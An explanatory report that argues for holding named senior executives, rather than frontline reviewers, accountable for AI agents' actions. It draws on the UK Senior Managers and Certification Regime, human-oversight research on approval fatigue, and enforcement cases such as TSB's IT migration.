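# Holding senior managers, not frontline reviewers, accountable for AI agents

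## Why look for an alternative to having frontline staff sign off what AI agents do?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as making payments or changing records, rather than only producing text or advice. Many organisations that use agents rely on frontline sign-off, a rule that an employee (the reviewer) must approve an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. When an approved action turns out badly, the name on the record is that of the reviewer, who is often fairly junior. Some legal regimes instead hold a named executive accountable for the systems and controls in an area of business. The best-known example is the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), which covers financial firms, and something like it might suit AI agents too.

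### How an approval step works

An agent works in a loop. Its model picks a tool and fills in the details (pay £40 to this account), the surrounding software carries out the request, and the model receives the result and picks the next step. An approval step pauses this loop before the software acts, so that a person can review the request. If the person approves, the action goes ahead; if not, the agent tries something else or stops. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long needed the user's approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

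Organisations have decent reasons for asking frontline staff to approve what agents do. Agents make mistakes, and some are expensive or irreversible. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing before launch cannot cover everything an agent might do, because developers build agents to find their own sequence of steps. Somebody therefore has to judge the actions as they come. The EU's AI Act also requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. And a recorded approval gives the organisation a reviewer to hold responsible when something goes wrong.

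An imaginary bank uses an AI agent to handle refunds. For each of 1,200 refunds a day, the agent reads the customer's complaint, looks up the transaction and proposes an amount. Three reviewers each work seven hours a day, which gives them 63 seconds per refund if they take no breaks. In that time, a reviewer has to read the complaint, find the transaction, compare it with the bank's refund rules and click.

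### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the agent proposes a refund of £4,000 when £40 was due, and a reviewer approves it. Calling the reviewer "responsible" could mean several different things, and much of the confusion about AI oversight comes from switching between these meanings.

Doing a task, being accountable for it, being legally liable for it and being blamed for it are different things. In a refund, for example, the agent proposes the payment and the reviewer checks it. Accountability is the obligation to explain how the work went and to face consequences if the explanation is poor. The head of the refunds department may be accountable for a payment she never saw. Legal liability exists where the law attaches compensation, a fine or a criminal sentence to what happened. It can fall on a company, a person or both, and civil liability to an injured party is separate from criminal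 guilt. Blame is the judgement by colleagues, journalists or investigators that somebody is at fault. It needs no procedure, and people can blame someone well before anyone has worked out the facts.

In principle an organisation could assign all four separately. With frontline sign-off, however, the employee who approves a refund tends to be held accountable and blamed for it, even though approving it is only a task.

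### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the blame falls on the nearest human operator.

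One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater, part of the plant's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started. But a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away, and a second set of valves, which should have let backup water through, had stayed shut since a routine test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed that these valves were shut. The operators also had no direct reading of the reactor's water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps.

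Newspapers blamed the accident on human error within two weeks, and the presidential commission wrote that the equipment would have coped if not for human failures. The operators did make the error, and Elish does not deny it, but she argues that they made it with false information, in a control room somebody else had designed, at a plant whose managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

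She finds a more structural version of the same pattern in aviation. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the certified equipment has by definition not failed, so only the pilot can have. Frontline sign-off works in much the same way. Once a reviewer has approved the £4,000 refund, the agent counts as having only proposed it and the control counts as having worked as designed, so the fault is assigned to the reviewer.

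Elish limits the idea to public perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, and does not extend it to legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses and for which the press blamed the computer. The accidents had come to light slowly, so inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer, and the technicians had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned. A refund reviewer is in a worse position than those technicians because the wrong amount was on her screen. It is much harder to see afterwards that she had a minute to notice it, with hundreds of other refunds waiting.

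### The Tempe crash

The death of Elaine Herzberg is the usual example of a case in which the law, and not only the press, singled out the human operator. On the evening of March 18, 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

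The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign fault or liability, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it detected that a collision was imminent, it did not brake hard, because Uber's engineers had left such emergencies to the driver. Vasquez was looking down, and the NTSB found that she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. It concluded that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it.

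The NTSB also listed the decisions by Uber that had made those seconds so important. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one so that it could run more cars. It rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also filled that role, without experience in safety management.

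The legal consequences were much less evenly spread. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported in *Fortune*. Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another Arizona county, took the criminal case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. She wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019), in a one-page letter that gives no reasons and does not discuss any Uber manager. She sent the case back for further review, and Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, and that a crash was only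 a matter of time with one person in the car, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Vasquez, the driver, had real control over the car and broke a rule she knew about, and paying attention would probably have saved a life, so she was not purely a moral crumple zone. The case is important because other people's decisions had also made her failure more likely and more dangerous, but only she was prosecuted.

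### What happens in 63 seconds

Even without a distraction like television, the refund reviewers are likely to end up approving nearly everything, largely because of the numbers involved in the job.

Suppose the agent gets 98 refunds in 100 right. Then 24 of the day's 1,200 are wrong, or eight per reviewer, scattered among 392 sound ones. A reviewer who approved every refund without reading it would be right 98% of the time. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a doubtful case uses the time for nine or ten refunds. Her manager can see the queue growing the same afternoon, but a wrong refund may not surface for months, if ever. Improving the agent doesn't help with this. As the NTSB noted in its review of research on automation, people are worse at spotting failures when failures are rare, so supervisors tend to become less watchful as a system becomes more reliable.

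Some of the most direct evidence on agents comes from programming. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are for harmless commands, so the figure proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore also had an outside vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each coding session, the vendor replaced a permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The share who did so was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

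These results call for caution because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and because Anthropic was arguing for an automated checker to replace manual approval (the checker blocked 89% of the same commands). Refunds are also easier to read than code. But the decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Some of the testers who saw the most requests may simply have been the fastest clickers. If even part of the decline is due to fatigue, however, that is a bad sign for the bank, where a reviewer who spends 63 seconds on each refund finishes her fiftieth within the first hour and has 350 left.

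*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) fits with this. It studied 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files and traced 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Since the study only covers things that went wrong, it can't show how often review works. It does show two ways review can fail, and more diligence would fix only the first. For example, even a conscientious reviewer has to guess when a refund screen shows an amount and a customer number but not the transaction behind them.

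Agent developers also acknowledge the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue, the habit of confirming without looking, is a core vulnerability. It also reports that Microsoft argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a human. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who supervise automation for long enough lose practice in the work itself. A reviewer who has not assessed a refund from scratch in a year may no longer be good at recognising a bad one.

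Under the bank's policy, a human checks every refund, but in practice the agent is close to acting alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise holds that where approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than the policy states. Ways to check for this, according to the paper, include measuring how long approvals take, how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal, and whether they catch wrong proposals planted as a test. The reviewers are not in a position to commission these checks.

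People still seem able to review properly when they have few decisions to make and understand what they are deciding. The same Anthropic users who refused 3% of permission requests rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. A plan is bigger than a single command and comes up less often, and the user presumably has a view about it. Whether reviewers get that kind of work depends on someone above them.

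### Naming an executive instead

Under the alternative, the bank names a senior executive, perhaps its head of customer operations, as the accountable owner of the refund agent. She answers for the whole system, including the 63 seconds reviewers have for each refund. Unlike a reviewer, she can change how many refunds the agent proposes, how many reviewers the bank employs, what their screens show and whether a £5 refund needs a human at all. If she sent only the 120 largest refunds to the reviewers, each refund would get ten and a half minutes. She could also cap what the agent may pay out, plant false refunds to see who notices, or turn the agent off. Reviewers might well stay on, and one who knowingly approved a bogus refund for a cousin would still have to answer for it, but a reviewer's approval would no longer be enough to settle who is accountable.

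ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 report from Wharton business school in which a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. In a survey of 2,025 office workers by the software company Asana, a third did not know whom to contact about an AI problem.

Advocates of making a named executive accountable can promise fairness to reviewers, who would stop taking the blame for failures that the design of their job made almost certain. They can also promise an incentive for care, because someone with the power to fix the system would personally have something to lose by leaving it as it was. Both promises could fail in practice. An executive under pressure may protect herself by giving reviewers a longer checklist to sign, and one who has never seen a colleague penalised may not feel much pressure to begin with.

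## How does the UK regime make a named executive accountable?

The SMCR grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, when the government used up to £133 billion of public cash to rescue British banks, and the scandals that followed. In 2012, after regulators caught traders manipulating Libor, an interest rate banks around the world used to price loans, Parliament set up a commission of ten MPs and peers to examine banking standards.

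In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards tried to explain why so few of the people in charge had faced any consequences. Senior bankers had relied on two excuses. One was that they had not known what their staff were doing, though the Commission suspected that some had taken care not to find out. The other was that everyone had been party to the decision, so no individual could be at fault. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects did it.

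The rules of the time made both excuses easy. Under the Approved Persons Regime, which came before the SMCR, regulators vetted people for important posts, but in practice nobody specified what each person was responsible for. When a bank failed or cheated its customers, regulators could rarely connect this to a particular executive. The regime did not cover many of the people involved in the Libor scandal.

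Some of what the Commission described resembles the refund reviewers' position. Senior managers in retail banks had set up incentive schemes that paid frontline staff well for selling products, and staff who didn't sell risked dismissal. Some senior executives did not know how strongly their bank's scheme encouraged mis-selling. The Commission wanted regulators to be able to take action against the people at the top, but it also wanted them to be able to punish more people further down, and it did not set out to protect junior staff.

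Parliament put much of this into the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. The new regime started on 7 March 2016 for banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms. It reached insurers in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later.

### Attaching a name to each area

Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. They designate certain jobs as senior management functions, including chief executive, finance director, chair of the board and head of compliance.

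The regime also has a catch-all function for an executive with overall responsibility for an area that no other function covers. Suppose the head of customer operations at the imaginary bank holds it. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), the holder should be the most senior person reporting to the board on that area. If she worked under a chief operating officer who reported to the board on customer operations, he would probably be the senior manager instead of her.

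The bank needs approval to appoint her. Before applying, it has to satisfy itself that she is fit and proper for the job, which involves a criminal records check and references from former employers. The median PRA decision took 28 days in the three months to February 2026, down from 62 a year earlier, according to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026).

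The regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, such as keeping criminals from using the firm to launder money. A firm has to give each one that applies to it to a senior manager, normally the most senior person who manages the area. Banks and the largest firms outside banking must also ensure that every part of the business has a senior manager with overall responsibility for it, so a refunds department, for example, should not be left without one.

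The application for approval includes a Statement of Responsibilities, which lists the areas the candidate will manage. The bank has to submit a new one when her responsibilities change significantly. It also keeps a responsibilities map, which shows how the whole firm is managed and who is responsible for what. Anyone can compare the map with the statements to check whether two executives are responsible for the refunds department or none is. An executive whose statement covers refunds would find it hard to claim later that a committee was responsible for the department.

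The FCA can also look beyond these documents to work out who was really in charge. Its *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) lists minutes, emails, telephone recordings and organisation charts among the evidence it may use. So an executive gains little by keeping refunds off her statement if she runs the department in practice. She can use the same kind of evidence to show that a colleague had taken it over.

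### What still applies to the reviewers

Certified staff rank below the senior managers and have jobs that could significantly harm the firm or its customers. They include mortgage advisers and many traders. The firm, not a regulator, has to assess each of them every year and certify that they are fit for the work. A refund reviewer probably wouldn't need a certificate.

She does have to follow the Conduct Rules, which cover nearly everyone at a financial firm apart from ancillary staff such as cleaners and receptionists. There are six, as set out in the FCA's *Individual conduct rules* (2023). Staff must:

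- act with integrity;
- use due skill, care and diligence;
- be open and cooperative with regulators;
- treat customers fairly and pay due regard to their interests;
- observe proper standards of market conduct;
- act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

Senior managers have four more duties. They must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and to see that it complies with the regulators' requirements. When they delegate, they must take reasonable steps to choose a suitable person and supervise how that person does the job. They must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about.

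A reviewer who approves refunds without reading them may therefore break the rule on skill, care and diligence. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, breaking a Conduct Rule is misconduct for ordinary employees and senior managers alike, and the FCA can act against either. Naming the head of customer operations as accountable does not release the reviewer from her own duties.

The reviewer has some protection. Under FCA guidance, an employee breaks a Conduct Rule only if she is personally culpable, meaning that she acted deliberately or fell below the standard that would have been reasonable in the circumstances. Those circumstances presumably include having 63 seconds per refund. But this protection is part of the Conduct Rules, and she would have it even if the bank had never named an executive.

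A reviewer is more likely to face action from her employer than from the FCA. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking a Conduct Rule, for instance with a formal warning or dismissal. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), many respondents to a 2025 government consultation found this reporting requirement too burdensome, and firms complained that it caught trivial cases.

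### The duty of responsibility

The Conduct Rules are about a person's own behaviour. The duty of responsibility begins with a failure by the firm. Since 10 May 2016, a regulator has been able to act against a senior manager under the Financial Services and Markets Act if:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the senior manager was at that time responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred;
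3. she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it from continuing.

The regulator has to prove all three. When the FCA extended the regime beyond banks, it explained that it has to show that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps, and that she does not have to prove she took them. If a tribunal has already decided that a bank broke the rules, an executive who was not involved in that case can still argue that the bank did not, so the FCA cannot rely on the earlier finding against her.

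Requiring a breach by the firm narrows the duty considerably. If the refund agent pays a customer £4,000 instead of £40, the bank has lost money but has not necessarily broken any rule. If the agent wrongly turns down hundreds of customers who are owed refunds, the bank may well have broken one, and the head of customer operations would have to think about what she did to prevent it. A long run of overpayments might also show that the bank's controls were below the regulators' standards, though one expensive mistake probably wouldn't.

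Parliament had originally planned a tougher rule. The Commission recommended that after a successful case against a firm, the relevant senior managers should have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps. The 2013 Act added a version of this reversed burden of proof to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. If a firm broke a requirement, the senior manager in charge of the area was guilty of misconduct unless she satisfied the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps.

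The reversed burden never took effect. In October 2015, five months before the regime was due to start, the government decided to replace it with the duty of responsibility, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Extending the senior managers regime to all FSMA authorised persons*. Parliament then passed the *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016*, which deleted the subsection that put the burden on the manager and instead required the regulator to establish that the manager had not taken reasonable steps. The duty came into force in this softer form.

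The law firm RPC, in *Enforcing the duty of responsibility against senior managers*, attributed the retreat to intense lobbying. It also argued that executives had gained less than they thought, because the regulators had drafted guidance on what they would expect of a senior manager. Anyone under investigation would need evidence that she had met those expectations, and so would again bear part of the burden.

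The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing, since an executive with good records will want to produce them whoever bears the burden. Suppose nobody can establish whether the head of customer operations ever asked how long her reviewers spent on each refund. That gap now counts against the FCA, whereas under the 2013 wording it would have counted against her.

According to Mondaq's *Latest FCA rules and guidance*, the duty arguably adds little to the Conduct Rules for senior managers, which already require reasonable steps to keep the business compliant. Those rules are easier to enforce in one respect, because the FCA does not have to prove that the firm broke a requirement. The FCA can use both the duty and the Conduct Rules against the same person. It can also claim that she was knowingly concerned in the firm's breach, which is a separate form of misconduct that ordinary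 employees can commit too.

### Penalties

For any of these kinds of misconduct, a regulator can fine a senior manager, publish a statement about what she did, suspend her approval or restrict what she may do under it. If it concludes that she is no longer fit and proper, it can withdraw the approval or ban her from working in regulated finance. An ordinary employee has no approval to lose but can still face a fine, a public statement or a ban.

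The Act sets no maximum fine. FCA rules forbid a firm to pay an employee's fine or insure against it, so the executive is supposed to pay it herself. A ban may well cost her more, because she would lose years of future salary.

The 2013 Act also created a criminal offence for extreme cases, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. A senior manager at a bank commits it by taking a decision that causes the bank to fail, if she knew of that risk and her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in her position. The owner of a refund agent is very unlikely to face this charge, because the agent's errors are unlikely to cause a bank to fail.

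### The 2026 reforms

After a decade, the government and the regulators concluded that the regime involved too much administration. They aim to halve the burden while keeping individual accountability. The Treasury, the FCA and the PRA published their decisions on 22 April 2026.

The regulators' own changes form a first phase. Most took effect on 24 April, and the FCA scheduled others for 10 July and 1 September. Many save firms some work. For example, a criminal records check now stays valid for six months instead of three, and a firm can certify an employee by email as part of their annual appraisal. The FCA estimated that removing overlapping certificates would cut the number of certified roles by about 15%. It also raised by 30% several of the size thresholds at which firms outside banking face the strictest version of the regime.

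Other changes in the first phase affect whether regulators can tell who is responsible at a given moment. Firms used to report changes to Statements of Responsibilities and maps as they happened. They now have up to six months, and if there were several changes they need only send the latest version. Some respondents worried that the regulators' records would become inconsistent. The regulator's copy may be out of date, but firms must still keep a full record, so an investigator should be able to reconstruct who ran refunds in a particular month.

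The regulators also relaxed the 12-week rule, which lets someone fill in for a senior manager without approval when a vacancy is temporary or unforeseen. Firms used to have 12 weeks to get a candidate approved. They now have 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can stay while the regulator decides, which may take another three months. In return, stand-ins must follow the Conduct Rules for senior managers. But for the duty of responsibility, the Act defines a senior manager as someone who has a regulator's approval, so the duty might not apply to the person running the department for nearly six months. The PRA rejected requests for an even longer period, saying that gaps in accountability could undermine the soundness of firms.

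A second phase depends on new legislation, which HM Treasury intends to introduce when parliamentary time allows. Its plans would:

- take the certification requirements out of the Act, so that the regulators can write a lighter version into their own rules;
- let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval;
- repeal the Act's detailed provisions on Statements of Responsibilities and leave these to the regulators as well;
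- repeal the statutory requirements to report breaches of the Conduct Rules and to train staff in them, while keeping the regulators' power to make such rules.

The FCA expected to consult on its part of the second phase later in 2026. None of the Treasury's proposals would remove the duty of responsibility, and senior managers appointed by notification would have the same obligations as those who need approval. The executive's obligations would therefore stay much the same, while the arrangements for staff below her would loosen.

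Most of the 58 responses to the Treasury's consultation were favourable, and several respondents considered the annual certificate a formality. Those with doubts worried mainly about gaps in accountability. A small minority thought certification helped maintain a culture of accountability below senior managers. Some respondents also warned that having too few senior management functions would leave no one responsible for some risks, or give the remaining executives too much responsibility.

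The plan to end the legal requirement that firms report every disciplinary case may matter more to refund reviewers than any of this. If the regulators ask for reports only of serious breaches, they will hear about fewer small lapses by junior staff. They have not yet written the rules that will decide this.

### Versions in other countries

Several other financial centres have built similar regimes. All require firms to record which executive is responsible for what, but they differ in who vets executives and what happens to those who fail in their responsibilities.

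Ireland's regime is the closest to the UK's. Since July 2024, its Senior Executive Accountability Regime has required banks, insurers and some investment firms to give executives statements of responsibilities and to keep a map of who is responsible for what. The Central Bank of Ireland approves people for the main posts, and they have a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas. Before the 2023 Act behind the regime, the Central Bank had to establish a breach by the firm before it could penalise someone for taking part in it. It can now pursue a person directly for breaking their own obligations.

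In Australia, the Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Firms register their "accountable persons" with the regulators, who, unlike the British regulators, don't vet each one in advance. The regime relies heavily on pay. Firms generally have to hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's bonus for four years or more, and they must reduce it if she fails in her obligations. Regulators can also disqualify her, but they generally can't seek a fine from her just for failing to take reasonable steps.

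Hong Kong's securities regulator took a lighter approach in 2017. Brokers and fund managers have to name a "manager-in-charge" for each of eight core functions, including information technology. The scheme was meant to clarify whom the regulator could hold accountable under its existing powers, and it created no new legal duties.

Singapore's version is lighter still because it consists of guidelines. Since September 2021, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, has expected firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions and to hold them accountable for their staff's conduct. Ignoring the guidelines is not an offence, but it can affect how the authority rates and supervises the firm.

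If the imaginary bank moved to Singapore, its head of customer operations might have much the same job description as in London, but the regulator there couldn't use an equivalent of the UK's duty of responsibility against her, because none exists.

### Senior managers and corporate crime

British criminal law also uses the term "senior manager", but to hold the company liable for the manager's crimes. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if one of its senior managers commits the crime while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The rule has applied to companies in every sector since 26 December 2023.

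The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 aims to make large companies easier to prosecute. Previously, prosecutors usually had to show that the offender was the company's "directing mind and will", which in a big company often meant a board member. The Act also covers offences by anyone who plays a significant role in managing a substantial part of the business. A person can meet this test without a regulator's approval or a Statement of Responsibilities. In the Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, the government proposed applying the same rule to all criminal offences.

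Under the SMCR, a regulator starts with the firm's breach and asks what the executive did to prevent it, whereas the criminal rule attributes an executive's own crime to the company. If the refund agent cheated customers without anyone at the bank intending it, the criminal rule would probably not apply, because no senior manager would have committed fraud. The head of customer operations could still have to answer for the bank's breach under the duty of responsibility.

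## What are "reasonable steps", and when have executives been penalised for not taking them?

The Conduct Rules for senior managers and the duty of responsibility both depend on whether an executive took reasonable steps. There is no definitive list of these steps. The FCA and the PRA have published guidance on what they would consider, but the PRA (2026) warns that its examples set no minimum standard and offer no safe harbour, so an executive who follows them all could still be found in breach.

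### How the regulators judge an executive

The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* defines reasonable steps under the duty of responsibility as those a competent senior manager would have taken at that time, in the executive's position, with the same responsibilities and in the same circumstances. The PRA similarly compares what the manager did with what it could reasonably have expected of her.

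Several of the FCA's 18 considerations concern what the manager knows. Both the FCA and the PRA ask what she knew and what she should have known, which weakens the excuse of ignorance that bankers gave the Parliamentary Commission after the financial crisis. She does not have to be an expert in everything she runs, but where she isn't, the FCA expects her to get a proper explanation from someone who is, and an independent opinion if the matter calls for it. The PRA also wants her to question the reports she receives.

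A senior manager may delegate, but the FCA looks at whether she chose someone competent and senior enough for the job, supervised that person and still understood the issue after handing it over. If she did these things properly, the FCA will not hold her responsible for what the other person did.

The regulators give heavy weight to how quickly and how well a manager responded once she knew, or ought to have known, that her firm might be breaking a rule. The PRA also considers what else she could have done at that point, since some problems leave few options.

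A regulator would also expect less of the head of customer operations at the imaginary bank if she had taken over the refund agent a month ago than if she had run it for three years. It would still ask how she had assessed the area when she arrived. Her predecessor would have been required to make an orderly handover.

The reasonable level of control depends on the risk. Under the FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules*, a business with a high-risk strategy needs strong controls and close monitoring.

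Regulators assess the manager's conduct at the time. The PRA says it does not intend to judge with the benefit of hindsight, and the FCA will not discipline a senior manager under the Conduct Rules simply because something went wrong in her area. Suppose executives at two banks buy the same faulty software after the same careful checks, and it fails at only one bank. Both executives took reasonable steps. An executive who checked nothing may have broken the Conduct Rules even if the software worked, although a regulator would probably never hear about it.

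In practice, hindsight is hard to avoid because an investigation usually starts after a failure, when everybody knows which of several hundred emails was the important one.

### TSB's IT migration

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid the following year and planned to move TSB onto a version of its own platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, was to build and run the new system with 85 subcontractors. TSB had no direct contracts with them, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023).

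Carlos Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he became TSB's chief information officer in October 2015. He held the regime's catch-all senior management function. His Statement of Responsibilities made him accountable for TSB's IT and for designing and managing the migration, and he was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register listed him as owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's services unstable.

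TSB had warnings. The few services it had moved to the new platform early, including cash machines and the mobile app, ran into problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that defects missed in testing had caused some of the incidents, and that recovery had been too slow. The same month, the chief risk officer reported to the board a concern that TSB could not see all the risks in what SABIS would provide, including risks from SABIS's subcontractors. By February 2018 SABIS had still not finished its system for supervising suppliers. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

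The migration was due on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. On 5 April SABIS sent Abarca a letter expressing confidence that the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. The letter also relied on confirmations from four subcontractors that SABIS regarded as critical, which it had requested only the day before. Three had replied, and the fourth did so on 10 April. Three of the four confirmations came with caveats about tasks or tests still to be done. At the time, TSB received only SABIS's description of the confirmations.

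On 12 April TSB gave Lloyds notice that it was leaving, giving up its fallback option of running a copy of the Lloyds system. Five days later Abarca signed a statement for the board that SABIS was prepared. Its only paragraph on the subject ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received a 972-page memorandum, but SABIS's letter was in an online data room rather than in the board's papers. The directors relied on Abarca's assurance, he relied on SABIS's, and SABIS relied in part on its subcontractors'.

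The data moved successfully, but the services failed almost at once. Customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and the problems affected all 550 branches. TSB took until December to get back to normal.

The PRA criticised Abarca for treating a supplier's expectations as facts. It did not blame him for the faults themselves, which were mostly in configuration, capacity and code. He could have asked which tests were unfinished, what the subcontractors' caveats were and whether SABIS had questioned their answers or just passed them on. SABIS completed the remaining tests on the day he signed his statement, so he could also have asked for an updated letter. After the trouble with the early services, he should have made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to deliver the rest.

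The PRA concluded that his handling of SABIS was "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position, although he had not been reckless. He had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he and TSB had always intended to wait until the platform was ready. TSB had also hired consultants who wrote more than 40 reports on the programme. The subcontractors' contracts met the outsourcing rules, but that was no defence because TSB still had to check what happened under them.

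The PRA announced his penalty in April 2023, five years after the migration. It penalised him under the Conduct Rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their business compliant, rather than under the duty of responsibility. The fine was initially £116,600, or 15% of his gross income of £777,357 in the 2017–18 tax year. A 30% discount for settling early reduced it to £81,620, or about five and a half weeks' income.

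The PRA and the FCA had fined TSB a total of £48.65 million in December 2022, of which the PRA imposed £18.9 million. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the PRA. The bank's fines and redress together came to about a thousand times what Abarca paid.

This is the closest precedent so far for an executive who relies on technology somebody else built. A bank that rents an AI agent may also depend on a supplier that depends on other suppliers, and the PRA holds that senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities. The precedent is limited because SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB and Abarca had once run part of it, so he was unusually well placed to ask questions. He also settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

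### The case the regulator lost

Eleven years earlier, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, lost a tribunal case against John Pottage, who ran the British wealth management business of the Swiss bank UBS in 2006 and 2007. The FSA had tried to fine him £100,000 over serious flaws in how the business managed its risks, though he had no personal part in the compliance failures. Spires (2012), in *FSA Fails To Make Misconduct Case Stick In UBS Supervision Test Case*, reported that the FSA had never before tried to impose such a penalty for inadequate supervision alone.

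The FSA mainly argued that Pottage had acted too slowly. According to Law Gazette's *Financial services*, it claimed that he had assessed the business poorly at the start and then failed to monitor it continuously, and so realised too late that it needed a systematic overhaul. The FSA thought he should have carried out a comprehensive review when he took the job, according to Orrick's *UK Upper Tribunal Finds Bank Executive's Compliance Actions Reasonable, Overturns FSA Decision* (2012), but he didn't order one until July 2007.

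Pottage took the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that decides disputes over regulators' penalties. In *John Pottage v The Financial Services Authority* (2012), the tribunal cleared him of misconduct. It considered that his actions before July 2007, when he dealt with problems as they came up, "were reasonable steps", according to City A.M.'s *FSA loses case against senior UBS banker*. JD Supra reported that the tribunal wanted clear evidence for what the FSA claimed he should have done when he was appointed, and that the FSA had not provided enough.

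The decision limits the standard by requiring a regulator to show that the manager acted unreasonably in the situation he faced. It isn't enough to show that the controls were bad and that a more energetic manager would have fixed them sooner.

Although Pottage's case predates the SMCR, it probably still carries weight. Pinsent Masons reported that the FSA accused him of failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that his business complied with regulatory requirements, and the Conduct Rule that Abarca broke has almost the same wording. The two cases differ mainly in the evidence. Abarca had a letter with visible gaps in it, six months of specific warnings about the supplier and a deadline after which TSB could not turn back. He then vouched for the supplier in writing. The FSA argued that Pottage should have recognised a larger problem from a series of separate ones, which is much harder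 to prove.

A new manager today might have a little less leeway than Pottage did. Both regulators' current guidance mentions assessing an area when taking it on, so a manager who skipped this would have to explain why. But the guidance does not require her to order a complete overhaul in her first months.

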